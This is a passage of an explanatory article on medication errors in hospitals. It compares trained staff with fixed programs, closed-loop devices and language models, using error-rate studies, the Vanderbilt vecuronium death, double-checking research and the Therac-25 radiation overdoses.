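# Machine errors and human errors in giving medication: whether AI systems fail in ways trained staff would not, and which tasks can be delegated to them

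## How a dose reaches a patient, and what counts as an error

A medication error is a departure from the correct drug, dose, route, time or patient, whether or not it causes harm. *Preventing Medication Errors* (Institute of Medicine, 2007) estimated that a patient in a US hospital experiences at least one a day on average. Outside hospital, patients and the relatives who look after them often make these errors too. In hospital, medication is mainly the job of clinicians, meaning the doctors, pharmacists and nurses who are trained and licensed to prescribe, check or give drugs. Machines now do part of that work. Pumps meter drugs into veins, some devices set a dose without anyone's approval, and AI systems that process text have begun to review prescriptions. It helps to know how an ordinary dose reaches a patient before testing the common claim that such AI systems fail in ways no trained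 person would, or deciding which tasks to give to machines.

### From the order to the vein

Heparin prevents blood clots, and hospitals often give it as a continuous drip. Too much causes bleeding, too little allows clots, and the right amount depends on the patient's weight. *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government patient-safety website PSNet, counts it among the riskiest drugs used in hospitals. *ASHP guidelines on preventing medication errors in hospitals* (Billstein-Leber, Carrillo and Cassano, 2018) describes who should act at each stage of getting a dose to a patient. The guidelines were written for the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), so they describe good practice in a well-equipped American hospital.

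In the first step, prescribing, a doctor assesses the patient, decides on heparin and enters an order in the hospital's computer system. A complete order gives the patient's identity, allergies and weight in metric units, then the drug, dose and route, and for a drip also the concentration and rate. The doctor may start from a standard order set, which is a template of the usual choices, and software may compare the dose with a permitted range and check for interactions with other drugs. In a hospital that still uses paper, someone must copy the order into the nurses' record, which adds another chance of error.

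A pharmacist reads the order and judges whether it suits the patient before anyone prepares or releases the drug. ASHP allows few exceptions, mostly emergencies. When staff proceed without this review, the prescriber takes over the pharmacist's duty to check the order, and so may be checking their own order.

The drug often reaches the nurse through an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked store on the ward whose compartments open once the pharmacist has approved the order. An override function lets the nurse take certain drugs before approval if delay would harm the patient. Because every override skips the pharmacist's review, ASHP wants hospitals to list which drugs qualify and to audit how often staff use the function.

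Heparin needs little preparation if the manufacturer supplies it in a ready-made bag. Otherwise, someone must measure and dilute it, either in the pharmacy before dispensing or on the ward afterward. In the pharmacy, a technician usually mixes the drug and a pharmacist independently checks the ingredients and quantities. Some pharmacies also use bar codes, robots, or scales that check the mixture by weight. ASHP warns that miscalculations in mixing can cause extreme overdoses and underdoses, especially in children, whose small doses require complicated dilutions.

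At the bedside, a nurse confirms the patient's identity in two ways, scans the bar codes on the patient and the drug, and connects the bag to an infusion pump. Most of the safety engineering is in this pump. A "smart" pump holds a drug library, which lists drugs with the doses, concentrations and rates that the hospital considers safe. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit cannot be overridden. Both the limits and the bar code scan can miss errors. If the nurse programs a heparin infusion without selecting heparin from the library, neither limit applies, and if the pharmacy has put a heparin label on a bag of something else, scanning the label will not reveal the mistake.

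The next stage is monitoring. A clinician uses blood tests to check how readily the patient's blood clots, and changes the infusion rate if necessary. Errors at this stage include skipping the test, taking the sample at the wrong time, and failing to act on an abnormal result. Many hospitals write down in advance how staff should respond to a result. In ASHP's example, a protocol should prescribe a faster insulin infusion when a patient's blood sugar is high, without a new decision from the doctor. The nurse then acts as part of a feedback loop, measuring blood sugar, looking up the adjustment, making it and measuring again.

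An error can start at any of these steps, and each step is also a chance to prevent one. *Systematic Steps to Diminish Multi-Fold Medication Errors in Neonates* (Pinheiro, Mitchell and Lesar, 2003) makes both points about newborns. Later in the process, nurses and pharmacists identify 30% to 70% of ordering errors, according to StatPearls, an online medical reference.

### What counts as an error

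Definitions of medication error vary, which matters when comparing machines with people. The usual American definition, which the US Food and Drug Administration adopted, comes from a council of professional bodies and regulators. *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (Gallagher and Melnyk, 2020) recounts the council's history. The definition covers "any preventable event that may cause or lead to inappropriate medication use" or to harm, including events involving packaging and drug names. The narrower definition at the start of this section (wrong drug, dose, route, time or patient) is better suited to comparing decision-makers, because nurses and pumps don't design drug labels.

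What counts as an error also depends on the standard used. Studies of administration use the doctor's order as written, so a nurse who gives a badly chosen dose as ordered has made no error by that standard, and neither has a pump that delivers it. Studies of prescribing require a judgement about what the doctor should have ordered. An AI system that recommends doses is assessed against this second, less settled standard, so its score and a nurse's score may not measure the same thing.

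The Institute of Medicine also distinguishes a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly, and errors of commission from errors of omission. Prescribing a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes is an error of commission. Failing to prescribe a drug that would probably have helped, or failing to give a dose the doctor ordered, is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find because checking the doses people gave doesn't reveal the ones they forgot.

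An adverse drug event is an injury from a drug, and it can happen without any error, as when a patient with no known allergy reacts to a correct dose of penicillin. Errors that cause no injury are much more common. PSNet uses heparin to illustrate the categories. If a doctor orders the wrong dose and the pharmacist stops it, that is a medication error. If the patient receives the wrong dose but by luck is not harmed, it is a potential adverse drug event. If blood tests reveal an overdose but staff respond badly and the patient bleeds, the event is "ameliorable", because a better response would have reduced the injury. The council's severity index sorts errors into nine categories by whether the error reached the patient and how much harm it may have done.

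The standard denominator for drug administration error rates is the opportunity for error, which is one dose given or wrongly omitted. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Berdot, Gillaizeau and colleagues, 2013) records two ways of counting opportunities that come to the same total. Suppose doctors on a ward order 100 doses, and the nurses give 96 of them, miss 4 and give 2 that nobody ordered. Adding the 2 unordered doses to the 100 ordered makes 102 opportunities, as does adding the 4 omissions to the 98 doses given. Dividing the 6 errors by 102 gives an error rate of 5.9%.

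Reported error rates depend heavily on which errors are counted, and even more on how they are detected. In the cross-sectional studies that Berdot and colleagues reviewed, the median rate was about 10% when doses given at the wrong time were excluded and about 25% when they were included. A dose counted as mistimed if it came more than an hour early or late. The Institute of Medicine cites a comparison in which three methods together detected 617 adverse drug events. Chart review found 65% of them, automated surveillance 45% and voluntary staff reports 4%. Comparing a machine's complete electronic log with a hospital's incident reports will therefore make the staff look far safer than they are. The council responsible for the standard definition of a medication error holds that error rates have no value even for comparing hospitals.

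A tenfold error is a dose ten times too large or too small, usually because of a misplaced decimal point or a confusion of units. If the point in "5.0 mL" is faint, it can be read as 50 mL, and if "units" is abbreviated to "u", "10u" can be read as 100. People also make tenfold errors when entering numbers on a keypad. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 error reports from a newborn intensive care unit and could identify a mechanism in 11, of which 6 were decimal errors. In one of those 6, a doctor had prescribed norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.03 mL an hour, but the pump was running at 0.3 mL an hour.

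### Three kinds of machine

A fixed program is software that follows rules people wrote and does the same thing whenever its inputs and internal state are the same. For example, if a hospital sets a hard limit on the heparin rate in a smart pump, the pump blocks every rate above it. If someone enters the wrong limit in the pump's drug library, the pump applies it just as consistently, and so blocks rates it should allow or allows rates it should block.

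A closed-loop device measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it without approval of each dose. The familiar example is an insulin pump that takes readings from a glucose sensor on the wearer's body and adjusts the flow through the day and night. It does roughly what the nurse with the insulin protocol does, at much shorter intervals and with no nurse. Its software may well follow fixed rules; what sets it apart is that nobody stands between the calculation and the drug. (Hospital literature, PSNet included, also uses "closed-loop" for linked systems of electronic orders and bar codes. Those don't compute doses from measurements of the patient.)

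A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces its answer piece by piece from learned patterns, without a hand-written rule for a drug such as heparin. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, the coded health records of patients in north-west England. The model had to read each patient's history and drugs, list any safety problems and propose what to do about them, as pharmacists and family doctors routinely do. It only gave advice, which a clinician then graded, and did not administer any drugs.

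### Four meanings of "an error a human would not make"

The claim that AI systems make different kinds of mistakes from people combines at least four separate claims, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

The claim that AI systems fail in ways trained staff would not may be about the causes of errors. A tired nurse who misplaces a decimal point and a language model that confabulates, producing a plausible-sounding figure with no basis in the record, can arrive at the same tenfold overdose. Investigators can't tell these causes apart from the dose alone. When staff make an error, investigators reconstruct the event and ask people what happened. With a model, they can rerun the case many times, changing one detail at a time. Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures of gpt-oss-120b and found that poor reasoning about context outnumbered factual errors by about six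 to one. For instance, the model would apply a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient. Clinicians can make this mistake too, and the study had no group of clinicians doing the same reviews for comparison.

The claim may instead be that the machine fails on cases any competent clinician gets right. Overall accuracy cannot show whether this is true. If a model and a pharmacist each get 90 of 100 cases right, they might fail on the same ten cases or have no failures in common. If their failures were unrelated, chance would predict about one shared case. Error overlap is the extent to which the actual number exceeds that. Measuring it requires giving both the same cases and reporting the results case by case.

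A third reading concerns doses so large or absurd that a clinician would notice the error at once. Evidence for this has to include the distribution of error sizes for both AI systems and staff. In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, a randomized trial using simulated resuscitations of children, 14 of 20 doses prepared by conventional methods were wrong, and the largest was about 52 times the prescribed amount. With an app that did the calculation, none of 20 was wrong. The simulations were stressful and the doses few, so the percentages shouldn't be generalized far, but the trial does show that people can also make fiftyfold errors. Clinicians may not notice a large error, either. According to PSNet's *Medication Overdose*, the volumes that pharmacies prepare for children are so small that even a tenfold overdose may not look suspicious.

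Finally, errors can differ in how many patients they reach. A nurse who misreads a label usually harms one person, but a wrong limit in a drug library goes to every pump that loads the library, and a flaw in a language model is present in every copy. Human errors can spread this way too, for example when a hospital prints a wrong figure in its insulin protocol. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for multiple failures that share one origin. Error rates per dose don't measure this spread, since a hundred unrelated mistakes and a hundred identical ones give the same rate. Measuring it requires tracing errors to their sources and counting the patients affected by each source.

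### What delegation turns on

Even if all four claims were true of a system, a hospital would still not know whether to use it. That depends on how often the system makes errors, how serious they are, how many patients they affect at once, and how likely someone is to catch them in time.

In a hypothetical comparison, one system makes bizarre errors in 50 of every 10,000 orders. Pharmacists and nurses stop 45 of them because they look bizarre, so five reach patients. A second system makes ordinary-looking errors in 20 of every 10,000 orders, and staff stop half, so ten reach patients. If the errors are equally serious, the first system does half as much harm, even though it errs more than twice as often. But it would do more harm if its five errors were all tenfold overdoses of heparin and the second system's ten were doses a few percent off. It might also do more harm if a single faulty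 update produced all 50 bizarre errors in one afternoon, faster than the pharmacy could check them.

So strangeness matters mainly through its effect on those four quantities, and that effect can be good or bad. The chance that an error is caught also depends on which step the hospital delegates. If a machine takes over the pharmacist's review, the hospital loses a person who was catching doctors' errors, and the machine has to be judged on the errors it misses as well as those it makes.

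## How trained staff make medication errors, and how often

A hospital deciding whether to give a task to a machine needs to know how reliably trained staff do it now. It also needs to know why they make errors, because a safeguard against one cause can be useless against another.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason set out the usual classification in *Human Error* (1990), sorting errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, as when a nurse means to press 8 on a pump's keypad, hits the key twice and sets the pump to 88. In a lapse, the person forgets to do something they intended, such as giving a patient's noon aspirin. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out correctly. For example, a doctor might order the standard dose for a patient with failing kidneys, not realizing that the drug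 will build up. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning harm, for example by skipping a required check because no colleague is free to help.

Training can prevent mistakes but does little to prevent slips, since the nurse who entered 88 already knew the right figure was 8. A hard limit on the pump might stop that slip, but not the doctor's mistake if the dose fell within the normal range. Violations are often a response to working conditions. If nurses break a rule because they can't finish their rounds otherwise, another rule is unlikely to help.

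An observer on a ward can see that a dose is wrong but usually not what the nurse intended, so most of the error rates below are hard to sort into Reason's categories. *The impact of a novel medication scanner on administration errors* (Tolley, Watson and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which slips and lapses were common when staff gave drugs, often in busy or distracting conditions.

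### What makes an error more likely

The best-supported risk factor is how the drug enters the body. Berdot, Sabatier and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, observed nurses in Paris and found the odds of an error were 3.3 times as high for injections as for drugs taken by mouth. When they excluded doses given at the wrong time, the ratio rose to 6.9. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, pooled four studies of children and got almost the same figure for intravenous drugs. Injections take more steps than tablets, because staff often have to calculate the dose, dilute the drug and set a rate, and they can make a mistake at each one.

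Emergencies add time pressure to the arithmetic. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* gives the example of adrenaline for a child whose heart has stopped. The dose is 0.1 mL per kilogram of a 1:10,000 solution into a vein, or 0.01 mL per kilogram of a 1:1,000 solution into a muscle. Both doses contain 0.01 mg per kilogram, so anyone who pairs the larger volume with the stronger solution gives ten times the intended amount. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports that observers recorded 17 deviations, 14 of them with major consequences, when staff calculated infusion rates or programmed pumps for intermittent infusions.

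Staff choosing a drug from a list can easily pick the wrong one when names begin alike, as in the fatal case described below. The evidence that interruptions and fatigue cause errors is weaker than commonly assumed. In Paris, interruptions had no detectable effect, but only 64 of the doses analysed involved one, and the result was compatible with anything from halving the odds of error to nearly doubling them. Chen and colleagues include an American study that did link errors in a children's intensive care unit to mobile phone interruptions. They could pool only two studies of night shifts, and the combined estimate was too imprecise to show whether errors are more common at night. Hours on duty are also a poor measure of fatigue. Tolley and colleagues found that nurses gave fewer doses late as their shift went on, perhaps because the morning round was the busiest.

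In the Paris data, each extra patient in a nurse's care raised the odds of an error by 22%, but the increase disappeared when the researchers excluded mistimed doses. The extra errors among busier nurses may therefore have been mainly late doses.

A 2024 study of children in hospital by Westbrook and colleagues found no association between medication errors and any characteristic of the nurse, according to the abstract reproduced on the website IVTEAM. This suggests that a hospital could not prevent most errors by retraining a few poor nurses. Errors were more likely with intravenous drugs, in the early morning and at weekends.

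### How often observers see errors

In the Paris study, a pharmacist accompanied 28 nurses on 72 drug rounds and then compared what each patient had received with the doctor's order. At least one error occurred in 415 of the 1,501 opportunities for error. Nurses gave 312 doses more than an hour early or late and omitted 60. They gave the wrong dose 8 times, or in about 0.5% of opportunities. The researchers left out emergency drugs, drugs given only when needed, and temporary nurses, so the results may not apply where errors seem most likely.

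Tolley and colleagues used a similar method on one ward of a UK hospital, before and after it introduced MedEye, a bedside scanner that identifies tablets and capsules by their appearance. Excluding wrong timing, they saw 51 errors in 1,069 opportunities for error (4.77%) before the scanner and 11 in 432 (2.55%) afterward. The drop was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for differences between nurses, patients and observers, and the pandemic had cut the second period short. The scanner stopped one nurse from giving the wrong drug, but it also misidentified a blood pressure tablet as an anti-sickness drug, which put a false entry in the patient's record.

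In 28 of those 51 errors, the nurse made a wrong entry in the record, such as marking a refused drug as taken. Another 17 were omissions, about half of them because the ward had run out of the drug. Five were the wrong form of a drug, such as a standard tablet instead of a slow-release one. Only one was a wrong dose (0.09% of opportunities), and the observer stepped in before the patient swallowed it. Tablets come in fixed strengths, though, so nurses have far less to calculate than they do with a syringe.

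*Drug administration errors in Latin America* (Assunção-Costa, Costa de Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reviews ten studies from Brazil and Chile and lets readers compare error rates in different settings with and without mistimed doses.

| Study | What observers watched | Error rate with mistimed doses | Error rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdot and colleagues, 2013 review | Hospital inpatients (median of cross-sectional studies) | 25.2% | 10.5% |
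| Berdot and colleagues, Paris study | Four adult wards | 27.6% | 7.5% |
| Tolley and colleagues, before the scanner | Tablets and capsules on one ward | 69.1% | 4.8% |
| Assunção-Costa and colleagues | Latin American hospitals (median of ten studies) | 32% | 9.7% |

Most of the difference between these settings comes from timing. Tolley and colleagues counted a dose as mistimed if it was more than an hour early or late, but the hospital allowed two hours. Under the hospital's rule, only about 9% of doses were mistimed.

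Wrong doses are a small share of the remaining errors. Across the 47 studies in the 2013 review that measured them as a share of all opportunities for error, the median rate was 1.4%. The median for giving a drug that nobody had ordered was 0.3%. About 1% is therefore a better baseline than 10% or 25% for comparing nurses with a machine that delivers doses. A machine that chooses the dose should instead be compared with people who prescribe. Chen and colleagues estimate that 28% of prescriptions for children in hospital contain an error, but the rates in individual studies range from about 0.5% to 66%.

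### Why the rates differ so much

Recent reviews haven't narrowed the range. Rajakumar, Rajah and colleagues (2025), in *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients*, found rates from 5.0% to 62.9%. Another 2025 review, *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms*, covers 13 studies with rates too different to combine. Chen and colleagues pooled their studies of children and found errors in 32% of doses given, but they advise treating this as a broad trend. Recent reviews also include old data; the studies that Rajakumar and colleagues used date from 2003 to 2019.

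Reported error rates vary partly because studies define errors differently. Some researchers count only departures from the doctor's order, while others also count departures from hospital policy or the manufacturer's instructions. A nurse's injecting the right dose slightly too fast may therefore count as an error in one study but not in another. The ten Latin American studies used four different definitions.

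Reported error rates also depend on how researchers detect errors. Among the studies of children, the lowest error rate for giving drugs was 3.2%, in an American intensive care unit where researchers used electronic health records and phone data. The highest was 89.9%, in an Ethiopian hospital where researchers watched the staff. The care probably also differed, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to care and how much to measurement.

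Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per dose or per patient. Chen and colleagues report that 54% of children in hospital experience at least one error. A 5% chance of error per dose would produce the same figure after 15 doses, if errors were independent. A system tested on single doses and a hospital that reports errors per patient could therefore perform equally well but have very different error rates.

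### Why most errors do no harm

A panel of doctors, nurses and pharmacists judged that 406 of the 430 errors in Paris had no clinical effect. The other 24 were serious or significant, mostly omissions, and none was life-threatening. Berdot and colleagues extrapolated that the whole hospital, with 800 beds, would still have more than 200 serious errors a month. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) estimated that roughly 1% to 4% of administration errors cause actual harm.

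Most medication errors do little harm, mainly because they are small. A cholesterol tablet taken 90 minutes late works about as well as one taken on time, and many drugs have a wide margin between the dose that helps and the dose that injures. Heparin and insulin have much narrower margins, so the average harm from errors across all drugs is a poor guide to the risk of letting a machine administer those two.

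Observational studies can also understate the danger of medication errors. The pharmacist in Paris intervened three times, once when a nurse was about to give five drugs to the wrong patient. Berdot and colleagues found no fatal errors in the 18 studies whose severity ratings they could put on a common scale, but fatal errors are so rare that an observer following a few dozen nurses wouldn't expect to see one. Information about fatal errors comes mostly from incident reports and court cases.

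### Tenfold errors in children

Tenfold errors are a particular risk for children, whose doses vary with weight. The most detailed count comes from Doherty and McDonnell, who searched five years of voluntary incident reports at a Canadian children's hospital. They found 252 tenfold errors, or about one per 1,600 patient-days (summarized in Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics*, 2012). The true rate was probably higher because reporting was voluntary.

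Almost 30% of these errors would have given the child a tenth of the intended dose. An underdose of an antibiotic or painkiller can be harmful but is easy to miss, because the child just doesn't get better. Morphine and heparin were the drugs most often involved.

Wrong calculations and wrongly programmed pumps were the leading sources of error. On many pumps the zero, the decimal point and the "enter" key are so close together that one finger can press two of them. Handwriting and typing also cause errors. If someone leaves out the space in "propranolol 10 mg", a reader can mistake the final "l" for a 1 and see 110 mg. Paper orders contributed to many errors, but computerized ordering failed to block almost as many. Staff also often overrode the alerts on pumps.

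Most of the 252 errors never reached a child, and U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm* reports that pharmacists most often caught them. But 22 of the errors (9%) caused harm. That rate is well above the 1% to 4% for administration errors in general, though staff may be more likely to report an error that hurt someone.

Voluntary reports from one hospital can't show how often such errors kill. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* cites a British review of 81 incidents between 1993 and 2000, which involved at least 1,144 children and at least 29 deaths. A wrong dose was the most common type of error, but the figures don't separate tenfold errors from smaller ones. Some incidents must have affected many children at once, even though no AI system was involved.

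### The death of Charlene Murphey

Trained staff can also make errors that look absurd afterward. In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a drug that paralyses the muscles instead of a sedative. The patient, Charlene Murphey, was 75 and recovering from a bleed on the brain. Her doctor had ordered a scan for December 26 and a sedative, Versed, to help her through it. According to a University of Florida summary (2022), Vaught was an experienced nurse filling in on the neurological intensive care unit that day and training a new colleague.

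When Vaught looked up Murphey in the unit's dispensing cabinet, the order for Versed did not appear. According to Michigan Public (2022), a radio station citing court documents, she typed "VE" into the search box without realizing that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam. She then triggered the override, which unlocked a much larger set of drugs, and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet showed vecuronium, the paralysing drug. The television station WBIR reports that she chose the first drug on the list.

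Vaught had more chances to notice the error, because the vial and the cabinet's screen both carried visible warnings, according to *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, an article from the US patient-safety organization ECRI. But she told investigators that she had not verified the drug's name, and she did not stay with Murphey after the injection. The vecuronium stopped Murphey's breathing, and Murphey was brain dead by the time anyone discovered the error. She died on December 27.

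Murphey's death could easily have stayed out of any count of medication errors. According to a timeline from SPN, nobody recorded the vecuronium in her chart or told the medical examiner about it, and the examiner at first attributed her death to natural causes. The hospital dismissed Vaught in January 2018, before an examiner's report, which UNT Health Science Center cites, gave the cause as acute vecuronium intoxication.

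In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of the more serious charge, reckless homicide, Patient Safety Solutions reports. Prosecutors treated the override as reckless, but a nurse educator from the same unit testified that nurses commonly used overrides because the cabinets were often slow to release drugs, according to Advisory Board (2022), a US healthcare research company. The hospital said a staff member had bypassed multiple safety mechanisms, in a statement printed in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*. A later section covers how the law should divide responsibility among staff, hospitals and machines.

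In Reason's terms, searching for Versed by its brand name was a mistake about how the cabinet worked, and taking vecuronium was a slip. Whether the override was a violation depends on whether the standard is the written policy or what nurses on the unit normally did. So the error was a series of ordinary failures, and a search function that matched drugs on two letters contributed to it. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a trained person can confuse a sedative with a paralysing drug.

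### Whether a second nurse catches the error

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. The second check helps less if both nurses tend to make the same errors, and it adds no protection if the second nurse simply agrees with the first. Researchers therefore distinguish an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the answer alone, from a primed check, in which the nurse preparing the drug shares information that may influence the second nurse, such as the expected dose.

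Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, on 92.5% of them and an independent check on only 1% (36 doses). For the doses that required it, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

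The results were better where double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of these 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower than for doses that one nurse checked alone. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to checks they choose to make, or perhaps more careful nurses ask for more checks. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations. The study also can't show whether independent checking works, because only 36 of the required checks were independent.

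Randomized trials have not settled the question. Koyama and colleagues found three in their review of 13 studies, all with serious limitations:

- In a 1992 trial on three Australian wards for older patients, the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which probably explains why both rates are so far below those that observers find.
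- A trial of 5,238 insulin injections found fewer errors with double-checking, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for which nurse gave the drug. They had also counted errors by anonymous self-report in the double-checking group and by record review in the other, which favours double-checking.
- In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, the researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. Every pair told to double-check caught the wrong drug, against 54% of those in the single-check group. For the wrong dose, the figures were only 33% and 9%. But the groups handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway.

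In an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check, which is the strongest result in favour of double-checking. In the simulated resuscitations of children, however, 29 errors were already present when the nurses came to the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and had not recognized the problem.

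*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why nurses skip these checks or do them superficially. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the drug is low risk all contribute. A junior nurse may also hesitate to correct a senior one. Koyama and colleagues mention the same deference, and add that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful.

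The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously* that the lack of good studies is no reason to abandon double checks. That seems fair for drugs such as heparin. So few errors cause harm that even a large fall in the error rate might prevent little harm in total. Double checks may be most valuable against rare catastrophic errors, which these studies were too small to measure. But a hospital that wants this protection has to give the second nurse time to work out the dose separately, and the nurses whom Westbrook and colleagues watched almost never worked it out separately.

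## How fixed programs have caused overdoses

Fatigue, interruptions and deference to a senior colleague don't affect a fixed program, but the people who write its rules make errors too. The best-documented example is the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine. It delivered radiation rather than drugs, but it worked much like an infusion pump. An operator typed in a prescribed dose, and software controlled the delivery.

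Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed 11 Therac-25 machines, five in the US and six in Canada. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, a Therac-25 gave a patient a massive overdose. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the computer scientists Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They couldn't get detailed information about how AECL had developed the software, and their explanation of the code relies partly on AECL's own description.

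### An overdose triggered by fast typing

The Therac-25 had two modes. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed a current about 100 times as strong. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The patient could receive an overdose if the machine produced the stronger current while the turntable was in the wrong position.

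On March 21, 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment. The operator, who was experienced and typed quickly, entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to skip past the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as operators normally did after a pause, and the beam came on again.

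The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit his arm. The operator couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died on May 1.

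The cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events. Several parts of the program ran side by side and shared data. As Leveson and Turner explain, one part set the beam and another moved the turntable. The part that set the beam read the operator's entries once the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen, and then spent about eight seconds setting magnets. It was supposed to check for changes during that time, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first delay, as pseudocode in *Therac++*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, shows. If the operator changed "x" to "e" after that, the screen showed electron mode and the turntable moved to the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program apparently had no check for a mismatch between the turntable and the beam.

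AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler overdose but could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could produce it at will. He found that it depended on editing the treatment data quickly. Operators edit faster with practice, so practice made this overdose more likely, although it usually reduces errors.

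### A counter that returned to zero

The last of the six overdoses, on January 17, 1987, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. The radiation beam was never supposed to come on in that position. After lining up the patient, the operator pressed a "set" button, which was meant to move the turntable into place for treatment.

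While the operator prepared the patient, the program repeatedly ran a routine that Leveson and Turner identify as Set-Up Test. Each pass added one to a stored number named Class3. If Class3 was anything other than zero, another part of the program checked the position of the equipment in the beam's path. If it was zero, the program skipped the check. The programmer had given Class3 a single byte of memory, which can hold only the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 therefore gave 0, much as a car's mileage counter returns to zeros after its highest reading. Starting from zero, the count went like this:

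| Pass through the routine | Value of Class3 | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 2 | 2 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

The Therac-25's Set-Up Test routine ran several hundred times during each setup. In a setup with 600 passes, it would skip the check on passes 256 and 512. The machine started its tasks every tenth of a second, so if Set-Up Test ran each time, the check lapsed for a tenth of a second in every 25.6 seconds. An operator who pressed "set" at a random moment would then have one chance in 256, or about 0.4%, of pressing it during a lapse. The real risk per treatment must have been much lower, because the Tyler machine alone had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. Presumably the timing mattered only in some treatments.

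At Yakima, the operator pressed "set" just as Class3 returned to zero. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path and neither the X-ray target nor the spreading magnets in use. The patient should have received a total of 86 rads, according to a passage from Leveson's book *Safeware* reproduced in the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*. He felt a burning sensation in his chest and died in April of complications from the overdose. AECL's simple correction was to have the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding one.

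Ordinary testing was unlikely to find either fault. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then admitted under questioning that he meant hours of use. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who concluded that testing probably won't reveal every error that requires an operator to act at a precise moment, so designers have to prevent such errors from being catastrophic.

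### Why an earlier machine only blew fuses

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had some of the same software, including the editing fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain sequences of edits caused the failures. New students kept triggering the fault because they made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways.

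No patient received an overdose from it, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that monitored the beam and stopped it from coming on. It also had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state. These worked regardless of what the software did. AECL designed the Therac-25 to rely more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the earlier safeguards.

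AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors. AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure. Leveson and Turner argue that the individual coding errors mattered less than a design in which one software error could kill a patient. After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position.

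### Why operators and the maker disbelieved the reports

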